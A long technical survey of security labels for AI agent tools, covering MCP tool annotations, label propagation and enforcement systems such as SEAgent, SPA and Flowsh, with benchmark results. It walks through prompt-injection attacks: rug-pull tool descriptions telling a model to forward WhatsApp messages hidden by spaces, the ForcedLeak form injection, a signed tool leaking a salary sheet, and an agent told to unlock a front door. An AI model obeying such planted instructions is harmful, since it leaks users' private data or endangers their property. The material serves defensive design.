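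A tool's hints also have to cover everything it can do. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (posting as SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a file manager that can read or delete files. Its author has to mark it as destructive, so the user gets a warning even when the agent is only reading a file. Morrow proposes that the client first send the server the arguments for a call and get back hints specific to that call. This would reduce needless warnings when the server is honest, but a hostile server would receive any private data in the arguments before the client had decided whether to allow the call.

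### Hints from a server that may lie

A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

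According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' March 2026 post, by Hungerford and colleagues, the specification calls every annotation a hint. Clients must distrust hints by default but may rely on them more when they have reason to trust the server. The developer documentation, in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

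The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. They already describe the worst case, so an author can only use the four hints to make a tool look safer, which is what a dishonest author wants. A client that ignores hints from an unknown server therefore loses convenience but no safety. But if an unknown server labelled its own output as untrusted, the client could believe it, since a false warning would at worst cause unnecessary caution. A standard label for red tools would therefore be useful even from unknown servers, provided that clients didn't treat a missing label as a sign of safety.

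Hungerford and colleagues reply that hints can inform a decision without guaranteeing anything. A client could use the hints in a policy, such as blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, and check them against other evidence. A company that needs to be certain a tool can't send data out should restrict the tool's network access or run it in a sandbox.

This is a good answer for a company that runs its own MCP servers, because it can trust its own hints about as much as the rest of its code. It helps less when someone installs a stranger's server. Hungerford and colleagues say that most clients take installation as the only sign of trust, so they treat a server with false hints the same as one with accurate hints.

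A company that controls both the server and the client can add its own labels without waiting for better standard hints. MCP tool definitions also have a `_meta` field for custom entries, whose names identify their owner, such as `com.example/colour`. The company could put Kellogg's colours there and program its client to apply them. Other clients would ignore the entry. The maintainers recommend trying new labels this way before proposing them for the standard.

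### Labels that travel with the data

Anyone can propose a change to MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Several proposals and discussions concern missing labels. Dumbris describes a March 2026 suggestion to add two hints, `sensitiveHint` for tools that handle sensitive data and `egressHint` for tools that can send data out. With `egressHint`, an author could mark web fetch as a risk in both directions and web search as a risk in one.

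SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, goes further and labels the results that tools return. The labels could mark sensitive data, private data, open-world content and suspected malicious activity, and record where the data came from. A search that returned several items could label each one separately. This would be more precise than colouring the tool. An inbox is red because anyone can write to it, but the agent may only need a message from the user's own payroll system, and the server could label that message as internal.

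The proposal also has rules for carrying labels through a session. As Dumbris summarises them, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a yes-or-no mark stays on once any result has turned it on, and the sources accumulate. If an agent reads the calendar, looks up a customer list and then checks the office opening hours, the session's label stays at least as sensitive as the customer list and includes all three sources.

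| Result | Its own labels | Session's sensitivity | Private? | Open-world? | Sources so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Low, open-world | Low | No | Yes | Calendar |
| Customer list | High, private | High | Yes | Yes | Calendar, customer database |
| Opening hours | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Calendar, customer database, office directory |

If the agent now tries to email someone outside the company, the client can detect that the session contains both private data and text from outsiders, and can block the email or ask the user. Sensitivity follows the maximum rule because reading the harmless opening hours doesn't make the customer list any less private.

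Something has to keep these running labels between calls, and the client is the natural choice because it handles every call. MCP sessions cannot do it, because the developers removed them from the protocol in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request is now independent and can go to any copy of a server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release announcement). Even before the change, a session connected a client to only one server, so it could not have covered a conversation that used several.

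A server that needs to remember something between calls can now issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Handles would be a bad way to carry security labels, because a model under an attacker's influence could leave out the handle or substitute one from a cleaner session.

SEP-1913 was not yet part of MCP in spring 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April, lists it as a draft, along with Morrow's proposal for checking arguments in advance. Model Context Protocol's index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is undergoing informal review. SEP-1913 still has to pass formal review, and it needs a working reference implementation to become final. It was not among the 36 accepted or final proposals in the index in May 2026. The charter also lists as an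 open question whether tool results should carry annotations at all. The group it covers, led by Morrow and Reichel, can only make recommendations.

### Compulsory labels

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that every MCP server be required to supply at least three labels. These would list the tool's capabilities, such as reading, writing or executing, and mark whether its data is confidential and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The capability label roughly corresponds to blue and an untrusted output to red, while the confidentiality label adds information that MCP's hints lack. Server authors could also answer "unsure", and the software would then ask the user before going ahead.

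Their main example has no attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleagues involved. With the proposed labels, software outside the model could block the email because it contains private data. Kellogg's colours would not prevent this leak if only the user could write to the calendar, since the agent would have used a blue tool and no red ones.

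The team tested the design in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the proposed policies, Alloy quickly found a sequence in which private data leaked into an external email. It found no such sequence once the policies were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. Alloy checked only sequences up to a fixed length, and the simulated labels were always correct.

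Even when a label is compulsory, tool developers can choose whichever answer causes them the fewest problems. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on in-house tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest using only approved vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels, and perhaps eventually checking some labels against the tool's code.

A tool can leak data even when its vendor is known. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool with a valid digital signature, which proves who published a program but not what the program does. The tool extracts text from documents and is allowed to send them to an outside text-recognition service. In their example, the tool receives a confidential salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy. When the agent later gives it an invoice that the service is allowed to see, the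 tool attaches the salary sheet to the same request. The invoice's label and the destination are both correct, but the label doesn't cover the salary sheet that the tool added.

Aun and colleagues tested such a tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can reach. The hidden data got out in every trial, under all seven configurations. They also generated 91 variants of malicious tools. A list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's server, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved destination.

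One solution is to take the labels from the company deploying the tool and limit what data the tool's code receives. Each call runs in temporary copies of the tool, and each copy gets only the data that its destination may see. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. The company no longer has to judge whether the tool's author is honest, but it must label its own data correctly.

### Labels from a language model

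A company that won't rely on tool authors' labels may have hundreds of tools to label itself. Kellogg used a language model to label his 200. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works while developing SEAgent, a system that enforces rules based on tool labels. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators the same descriptions of 80 simulated tools, including each tool's inputs and outputs. The model and the humans independently assigned five labels to each tool, 400 in all.

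| Label | What it describes | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the tool acts on the local system, an outside service or a physical device | 1.0000 |
| Integrity | Whether its output is trusted or unfiltered | 0.9217 |
| Action | Whether it reads, writes or executes | 0.8884 |
| Privacy | Whether its output contains personal data | 0.8723 |
| Sensitivity | Whether the potential harm is low, moderate or high | 0.7670 |
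| Overall | | 0.9456 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. Two people who each coloured a random tenth of the tools blue would still agree on 82% of them, because 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

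Labels can contain a serious mistake even when kappa is very high. Suppose a person and a model each colour 20 of 200 tools blue. They agree on 198, but the model misses one blue tool and wrongly colours a harmless one blue. Then κ = (0.99 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.944, almost the same as o1's overall score. If the missed tool is the one that sends email, the colour rule no longer stops agents from combining it with red tools. In the office assistant example, this error would permit 14 more sets of tools, each containing both send email and a red tool. Kappa gives this error the same weight as colouring a harmless tool blue, which only causes inconvenience.

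Ji and colleagues found a dangerous error by the o1 model, which labelled a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity. The human annotators labelled it moderate because an attacker could use it to send the user to a phishing site. SEAgent's rule against injected instructions covers only tools of moderate or high sensitivity, so the model's label would have exempted this tool.

The overall kappa also overstates how well the model did on the hardest judgements. The five separate scores average 0.89. The overall score is higher probably because it pools all 400 labels. Pooling lowers the agreement expected by chance, because a label such as "read" can never match one such as "personal". Sensitivity, the closest of the five to Kellogg's idea of a critical action, had the lowest agreement. It may be the hardest to judge from a description, because the harm a tool can do depends on what its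 owner cares about.

Even perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) wouldn't show that the labels are accurate, because the model and the humans read the same descriptions and a false one could have misled both. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted source. If that assumption is wrong, an attacker could also write a description designed to make the labelling model classify a dangerous tool as safe.

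The team recommends that people check the model's labels, but people can be tempted to relax a label that blocks useful tasks. In one test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. This would have allowed both tasks, but Wikipedia is red by Kellogg's definition because anyone can edit it.

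### Correct labels that stop being true

A correct label can become wrong later, because an MCP server can change its tools' definitions after the user has approved them. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs. A user connects an agent to WhatsApp through one server and also installs an attacker's server, which offers a tool that gives a fun fact of the day. Later, the attacker replaces that tool's description with instructions for the model to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number instead of the intended recipient, and to include the user's earlier messages.

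The client shows the user the outgoing message for approval, but the attacker instructs the model to put a long run of spaces before the stolen messages. In Cursor, the coding program used in the demonstration, the spaces pushed the stolen messages off the side of the screen, and Cursor hid the scrollbar by default.

The WhatsApp tool for sending messages did what its author claimed, and a blue label on it would have been correct. The attack also didn't require the agent to call the fun-fact tool. The client adds every tool's description to the model's input, so the model received the attacker's instructions along with the tool list. Software that taints a session only when the agent calls a red tool would have marked this session as clean. To prevent this, it has to treat the tool list from an untrusted server as red input.

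Willison recommends that clients show users the tool descriptions and alert them to any change. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification uses a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a tool's description and input format, which changes if either does. A fingerprint calculated from these alone would miss a change to the annotations, such as a tool newly marked as read-only, so the annotations should be included too. InfoQ recommends saving the approved definitions when a team registers a server, so that somebody can review any later version against them. None of these measures detects a server that changes its code but keeps the same descriptions.

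Sometimes nothing about the tool changes. In September 2025, the security company Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak, a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report, rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10. An attacker could hide instructions in the description field of a company's public enquiry form. Salesforce would store the enquiry among the company's customer records. When an employee later asked the agent to process it, the agent would follow the instructions, collect other customer data and put it in the web address of an image on the attacker's server.

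Salesforce had a list of trusted domains for such addresses, but the registration of one had expired. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly. From then on, data sent to a trusted address at that domain went to them.

In Kellogg's terms, two labels were missing. The customer database looked like internal data, but it should have been red because anyone could add text to it through the form. Sending data to the expired domain should have been blue. That label was presumably unnecessary until Salesforce's registration of the domain lapsed, and the lapse would not have changed a fingerprint of the agent's tools.

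Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce deployed a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list. The fix closes the route that Noma found, but if another domain on the list expires, whoever buys it will be trusted until somebody removes the entry.

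## How are labels enforced while the agent runs?

Labels protect an agent only if software checks them before each tool call. The software must also label anything the agent makes from several sources and decide how long that label lasts. Some tools, such as a command line, can do so many things that no single label fits them. Three systems from 2026, SEAgent, SPA and Flowsh, handle these problems differently but start from much the same rule.

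### Combining labels

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, review the simplest form of the rule. Every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Data made from several sources takes the worst of their labels, so a summary of nine internal reports and one web page is U. With ⊔ meaning "combined with":

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, and U ⊔ U = U.

The agent's context, which is everything in the model's input so far, also has a label, and a single U result makes it U. The software allows a critical action only if the context and all the relevant arguments are T.

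The context has to take the worst label among its inputs because a language model mixes them all, and nobody can reliably trace an output back to particular inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this tracing problem as an open research challenge. It also counts the labels and the software that combines them among the parts of the system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure.

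Suppose a user asks an agent to share the budget folder with a colleague, Priya, and then pay an invoice that arrived by email.

| Call | Critical? | Context before | Arguments | Outcome | Context after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Priya in the staff directory | No | T | T | Runs | T |
| Share the folder with Priya | Yes | T | T | Runs | T |
| Read the invoice email | No | T | T | Runs | U |
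| Pay the account named in the invoice | Yes | U | U | Blocked | U |

So far this is the same as applying Kellogg's colours to a session, except that arguments have their own labels. Suppose the software kept the invoice out of the model's input and gave the model only a placeholder for the account number. The context would still be T at the fourth call, and the decision to pay would come from the user alone. But an attacker may have written the account number, so that argument is U and the software still blocks the payment. Without this check on arguments, an attacker could collect the money without influencing the model.

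A second label records who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. Kim and colleagues let data leave if the context and arguments are T or if every recipient may read the data. A user with a clean session can therefore send confidential figures to an outside auditor. An agent that has read hostile web pages can keep browsing as long as it holds nothing private. This includes the research assistant that Meta's rule permits and Kellogg's forbids.

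### SEAgent's graph

SEAgent is the system for which Ji and colleagues tested labels produced by a language model. It checks the path between two tools instead of updating a single label as the agent runs. Each tool has the same five labels as in that test: object, action, sensitivity, integrity and privacy. Agents and document databases also have an integrity label. An integrity label of "unfiltered" means untrusted.

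For each request, SEAgent builds a graph that starts with an arrow from the user to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a point for that call, records the arguments, and draws an arrow from the agent to the tool. When the tool returns a result, SEAgent draws an arrow back to the agent. It also draws arrows for messages between agents. A path through the graph shows how the output of one tool could have influenced a call to another.

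Before a call runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. Each policy has a goal (allow, deny or ask), a pattern for the path, and conditions on the labels. The conditions can also test an argument, such as whether a web address belongs to a certain domain. SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and stops at the first match. If the goal is "ask", the user sees the path and an explanation of the risk, and can refuse, allow the call once, or always allow the same pattern.

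### The main injection policy

The main policy against prompt injection has the goal "deny". It applies when a path leads from one tool, A, through an agent to another, B, and four conditions hold. The last column shows how these conditions apply when a user asks the agent to add the meeting in Anna's email to the calendar. It uses the labels Ji and colleagues gave AgentDojo's tools.

| Condition | Purpose | Anna's email |
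|---|---|---|
| A's object is external | The data comes from an outside service | The mail reader is external |
| A's output is unfiltered | An attacker could have written it | The mail reader is unfiltered |
| B's action is write or execute | B does more than look something up | Creating an event is a write |
| B's sensitivity is moderate or high | A wrong call could cause harm | Creating an event is moderate |

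All four conditions hold, so SEAgent would refuse to create the event. It would treat an attacker's email with a fake meeting the same way, because the path and the labels are identical. In Kellogg's terms, the first two conditions make the mail reader red and the last two make the calendar tool blue.

A separate policy blocks the email-sending tool whenever the agent has used a high-sensitivity tool that returns personal data, even if no untrusted text is involved. Ji and colleagues label a tool for reading bank account details as trusted, personal and highly sensitive, so a user could not have the agent look up a balance and email it to an accountant.

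Two more policies cover document databases and other agents. If either is unfiltered, nothing it supplies may lead to a call above low sensitivity. Ji and colleagues show why the policy on agents matters with an attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which several agents share messages. A user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search, and the smart-lock agent complies. Checking each agent's tools separately would find nothing wrong, because the search agent can't operate the lock itself and the lock agent doesn't read web pages. SEAgent blocks the call because its graph contains a path from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

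### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

On AgentDojo, injections succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. The rate fell most in the office-chat tasks, from 84.13% to zero.

Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent on InjecAgent, the benchmark that supplied the tools for their labelling test, and added a version in which the attacker plants instructions in a document database. Across the nine categories of attack, the success rate ranged from 7.19% to 80.00% against the unprotected agent and was zero against SEAgent. SEAgent's policies were triggered about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. In the other runs, the model had presumably ignored the injection, so there was nothing to block.

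These results show that the policies cover the attacks in the two benchmarks, but not how much they interfere with ordinary tasks, because the team reports attack success on AgentDojo but not utility. Utility could well be low, since under the team's own labels SEAgent would refuse an ordinary office task like adding a meeting from an email.

Instead, the team measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools and no attacks. The score is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the correct answer.

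| Tools needed | Unprotected agent | SEAgent | Harmless tasks that SEAgent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The 5.13% consists of the two Wikipedia tasks already mentioned. This low rate of false alarms is encouraging, but it depends on how often tasks require the agent to act on outside text, which seems to be rare in API-Bank. The checks add almost no delay, averaging 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate test with several agents.

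### What the policies leave open

SEAgent's policies list known dangers, and it allows any call that matches none of them. Ji and colleagues present these policies as a baseline for others to extend, and the published set has some large gaps.

The instructions for the labelling model class "fetching web information" as reading, but the injection policy covers only writing and executing. The policy would therefore not stop an injected agent from putting a secret in the address of a page it fetches.

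Requiring tool A to be external creates another gap. Ji and colleagues label a terminal as local and unfiltered. Suppose the agent uses it to open a file that the user downloaded yesterday. If the file contains an injection and the agent then tries to transfer money, none of the published policies would match, so the transfer would go ahead.

The published pseudocode compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of points. The injection policy's pattern has three points, so the pseudocode, read literally, would miss an injection that passed through two agents on its way to a dangerous tool. Ji and colleagues write that their wildcards cover indirect paths. The program may therefore differ from the pseudocode, but anyone adopting it should test whether it catches such injections.

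Blocking unmatched calls by default would close all these gaps, but the company would then need a policy for every harmless path its agents use, and each missing policy would stop somebody's work.

Labelling Wikipedia as trusted, the team's fix for the two false alarms, would make the agent less safe. The injection policy would no longer apply to anything the agent read there, so an edited article could lead to a payment as easily as to an appointment. SEAgent's policy language would let the company instead add a more specific policy that requires the user to confirm an appointment after the agent has read Wikipedia, while keeping payments blocked.

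Asking the user has its own risk, because choosing "always allow" creates a permanent exception that overrides the general policies. If someone did this for calendar events created from emails, the exception would presumably also cover a later email from an attacker, since it follows the same path.

### Labels between requests

Users often refer back to earlier requests, so the software has to decide what to do with the labels between requests. Ji and colleagues give examples of two obvious mistakes. Suppose the agent searches the web, and the user later makes an unrelated request for a photo. If SEAgent kept the graph from the first request, it would connect the search to the photo and raise a false alarm. If it cleared the graph but left the search results in the model's input, it could miss an attack. A malicious page might contain an instruction to grant location access on the next request.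 That instruction would still be in the model's input, but the new graph would have no arrow from the search.

SEAgent therefore clears both after every request. It keeps past requests and tool results in a store, with each entry numbered and its source recorded. When a new request arrives, a separate language model reads the store and returns the numbers of the relevant entries. SEAgent adds those entries to the agent's input and draws an arrow in the graph from each tool that produced one. In one of the team's examples, the user is going out for the evening and asks what to watch out for. The model picks a note about a meeting and a text message asking someone to open the gate at nine. If text messages are unfiltered and the agent then tries to open the gate, the graph contains the path that the injection policy checks for.

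The selecting model can't remove a label, even if an attacker's text misleads it, because it only returns numbers. But the store can lose one, because its formal definition restores an arrow from the tool that produced an entry and not from the earlier sources that influenced the call. Suppose an agent reads an invoice emailed by an attacker and saves the account number with a note-taking tool, which the company labels as trusted and low in sensitivity. The tool's confirmation repeats the number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay the account in the note, and the selecting model picks only the confirmation. The new graph contains the trusted tool but not the email, so SEAgent would allow the payment. If the user had asked for both steps in a single request, the email would still have been in the graph and SEAgent would have blocked the payment.

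The store may also reduce accuracy somewhat. When Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on API-Bank's original conversations, it scored 50.00% on two-tool tasks, against 74.39% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on the other tasks, so the overall scores were closer, at 68.29% and 72.97%. The team calls the difference modest and doesn't explain the two-tool result. The selecting model may have left out entries that the agent needed.

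### SPA stores the label with the data

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) describes a design that avoids this flaw. Its planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and never sees what the tools return. Other software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any step would break the rules. When a step uses several values, its result takes the worst of their labels, and SPA saves that label with the result. A confirmation containing an attacker's account number would therefore stay untrusted, whichever tool produced it.

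SPA also labels decisions. If a plan unlocks a door only when an email contains a certain word, the sender controls whether the door opens, even though no text from the email reaches the lock. SPA therefore treats everything that depends on that test as influenced by the email.

SPA stores each result for later requests, along with its label and a description that the planning model wrote in advance. Of these, the planning model receives only the description when it writes the next plan. In Girrens and Wang's example, on Monday an agent retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. The planning model uses the description to write a plan that retrieves the stored invoice and pays it. The checking software rejects the plan because the account number is untrusted.

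SEAgent would probably block this payment too, if its selecting model picked the invoice itself. But it would first put the invoice, including the malicious instruction, back into the agent's input, where the instruction could influence any action the policies don't cover. In SPA, the instruction never reaches the planning model.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a new version, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests.

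| Benchmark | Label checks | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Attacks on SPA almost never succeeded even with the label checks off, so most of the measured protection came from planning in advance. Turning the checks on removed nearly half of the utility, mainly because many legitimate tasks use an outsider's data in an important action. SEAgent's results leave out this kind of loss, and the two systems are too different to estimate it from SPA's figures.

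The benchmark probably understates how much the checks help, because its attacks mainly plant instructions in tool results, while the checks also guard against false values, such as a wrong account number. The benchmark is also a weak test of delayed attacks, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge. When they let the planning model see stored values, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and utility rose from 62.5% to 65.9%. An attacker who designed injections for the second day might have succeeded more often.

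The agent could still use stored values that were hidden from it. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved the right earlier result in 89.9% of cases where it was available. The result was unavailable in about a fifth of cases because the earlier request had not produced it.

### Why one label fails for a shell

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Coding agents depend on it, and other agents increasingly use it to search files or convert documents. The agent's software treats it as one tool with one argument, the command. But that command can read any file, contact any server, or download a program and run it. Nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, since a short command may start a script that starts several other programs.

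SEAgent labels a terminal as local, execute, high sensitivity and unfiltered. These labels are too strict for commands, because once the agent has read anything from an outside source, the injection policy blocks every command, even one that only lists the files in a folder. They are also too lax for output, because the terminal counts as local, so text that arrives through it doesn't trigger the policy.

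The two common alternatives are human approval and a sandbox with fixed limits. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the requests they get from Claude Code, and pay less attention as the number of requests grows. A sandbox can block access to certain folders and sites, but whether a web request is safe often depends on what the command has already read.

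### How Flowsh follows a command

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, labels what a command actually does. It runs each command in a sandbox that has only two monitored connections to the outside, one for files and one for the network. The command starts with the label of the agent's context. Flowsh notes each file the command opens and each server it contacts, and combines their labels with the command's own:

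ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

The argument label matters only if the agent's software fills placeholders in the command with stored data.

Flowsh treats file changes and network requests differently because only file changes are reversible. While a command runs, its file changes go to a temporary layer over the real files. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks its final label against every file it would change. If the rules permit all the changes, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise the user accepts or rejects them together, since applying only some of them could leave the files inconsistent. Flowsh checks each network request before sending it, using the command's current label. If the rules forbid the request, Flowsh blocks it, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.

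In the tests, an untrusted command could write to the task's working folder and a temporary folder. It needed approval to change protected files, such as scripts that run automatically at login. Network requests followed the either-or rule for outgoing data.

Flowsh also stores the label with each file that a command creates or changes. If an agent downloads a stranger's script on Monday and runs it in a new session on Friday, the script is still untrusted, and so is everything it produces. This closes the gap that SEAgent leaves for local files.

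In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find related research and compare it with a confidential project. One of the papers, a PDF, contains an injected instruction to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the project's design document. The package would send the document to the attacker. Flowsh lets the agent search, download and read without interruption. It prompts the user only about installing and running the package, with a warning that this could overwrite protected files and leak confidential data.

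Flowsh catches this because the PDF had already made the context untrusted. The test configuration labels package repositories, the public sites where programmers download shared code, as trusted. Anyone can publish on some of the largest, so they have the same problem as Wikipedia. If a user with a clean session asked for a malicious package by mistake, its code would run with a trusted label, and Flowsh would let it change protected files and send private data anywhere.

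One label for a whole command is also imprecise. Flowsh counts a file as read if the command merely opens it, and gives a single label to everything from a site like GitHub, which hosts both strangers' code and the user's own. If a command writes a file and then opens a confidential document, the written file still gets the confidential label. These errors lead to extra requests for approval.

### Flowsh's results

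The team ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks built from those tasks. Once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker could choose everything the model wrote. The results therefore don't depend on the model's resistance to injection or on the attacker's wording.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simpler label system. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one combines Claude Code's settings for cloud and local use, and the strict one makes all files read-only and lets the shell reach only package repositories. The simpler label system treats all shell output as untrusted and private, and requires approval for every command. One set of runs had a perfect approver, who rejected every call an attack had influenced and accepted the rest, and the other set had no approver.

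| Defence | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attack success, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

Without an approver, Flowsh completed more tasks than any other defence that stopped every attack. With an approver, its completion rate was within eight percentage points of the lax sandbox's, and it asked for less than a fifth as many approvals. The difference in approvals was larger on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 harder command-line tasks without attacks, where Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task and the lax sandbox needed 9.7. Flowsh completed 67.8% of these tasks and the lax sandbox completed 77.5%.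 Some of Flowsh's failures were unrelated to labels. It stops every program when the command that started it ends, and 21 of its 86 failed runs needed a program, such as a server, to keep running.

No attack succeeded, which is strong evidence that the rules prevent the two harms tested, overwriting a protected file and sending private data to the attacker. The rules target exactly these harms. They would not stop an attacker from damaging files in the working folder, which untrusted commands may change freely, but the label would mark the damaged files as untrusted.

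The approval figures assume that the user never makes a mistake. Fewer requests should help real users pay attention, and in 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack. But Kim and colleagues have not tested whether users make better decisions with Flowsh's warnings. Flowsh also slows the agent. A typical shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

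Enforcing labels reduced task completion only when a task needed both untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs of these tasks with an approver, at about 2.5 approvals per completed task, and 6 of 27 without one. When a task needed only trusted data or only public data, Flowsh completed all 24 runs without an approver.

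## Can an agent still be useful after reading untrusted content?

Suppose Anna emails to propose lunch on Friday, and the user tells the agent to add the meeting in her email to the calendar. As in the SEAgent example, the label rules block this because the agent has to read the email before it can create the event. A user whose harmless requests keep being blocked may well turn the protection off.

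Several systems let the agent finish such a job while keeping the label rules. Most keep the email's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Alternatively, a person or another model can approve the text as trustworthy, but the evidence suggests that people judge this poorly.

### Why a session stays tainted

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if the monitor blocks a call because the session isn't trusted enough, the agent can't unblock it by reading more. The session's label combines a trust level with the set of people who may see the session's data. With 50 possible readers and two trust levels, the label can become more restrictive at most 51 times, but a single email from a stranger is enough to lower the trust level.

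This problem is less severe in ordinary programs. When a program tests an untrusted value, the value's influence can end with that branch of the code. An agent decides what to do next after each thing it reads, so *Trident* argues that the branch never ends and every later action inherits all earlier labels.

An agent loses much of its usefulness when its tools are restricted after it reads untrusted content. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) added label checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 37.0% for office work, from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for workplace chat. The share for travel hardly changed, because most travel tools could still run after the agent had read untrusted content, as long as no private data leaked.

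Kravchenko and colleagues built APPA, a system that gives the agent ways to recover from a blocked call, and tested how much these help by removing them. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step corporate tasks that the team wrote, the full version of APPA completed 88% of runs with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. It completed 56.5% when the agent could not read risky content in a separate branch, and 35.0% when the monitor did not suggest remedies for a blocked call. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions.

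### A planner that never reads the email

The oldest way out is to divide the work between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the tools to a planner that sees the user's request but no untrusted text. A separate reader handles the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. The calendar request would go as follows:

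1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the reader to extract the meeting's title, time and guests from `$VAR1`.
3. The controller stores the reader's answer as `$VAR2`, again without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the real values.

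If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it but has no tool for sending mail. At worst, it can write something odd in `$VAR2`. The planner's input contains no untrusted text, so the decision to create an event comes from the user alone.

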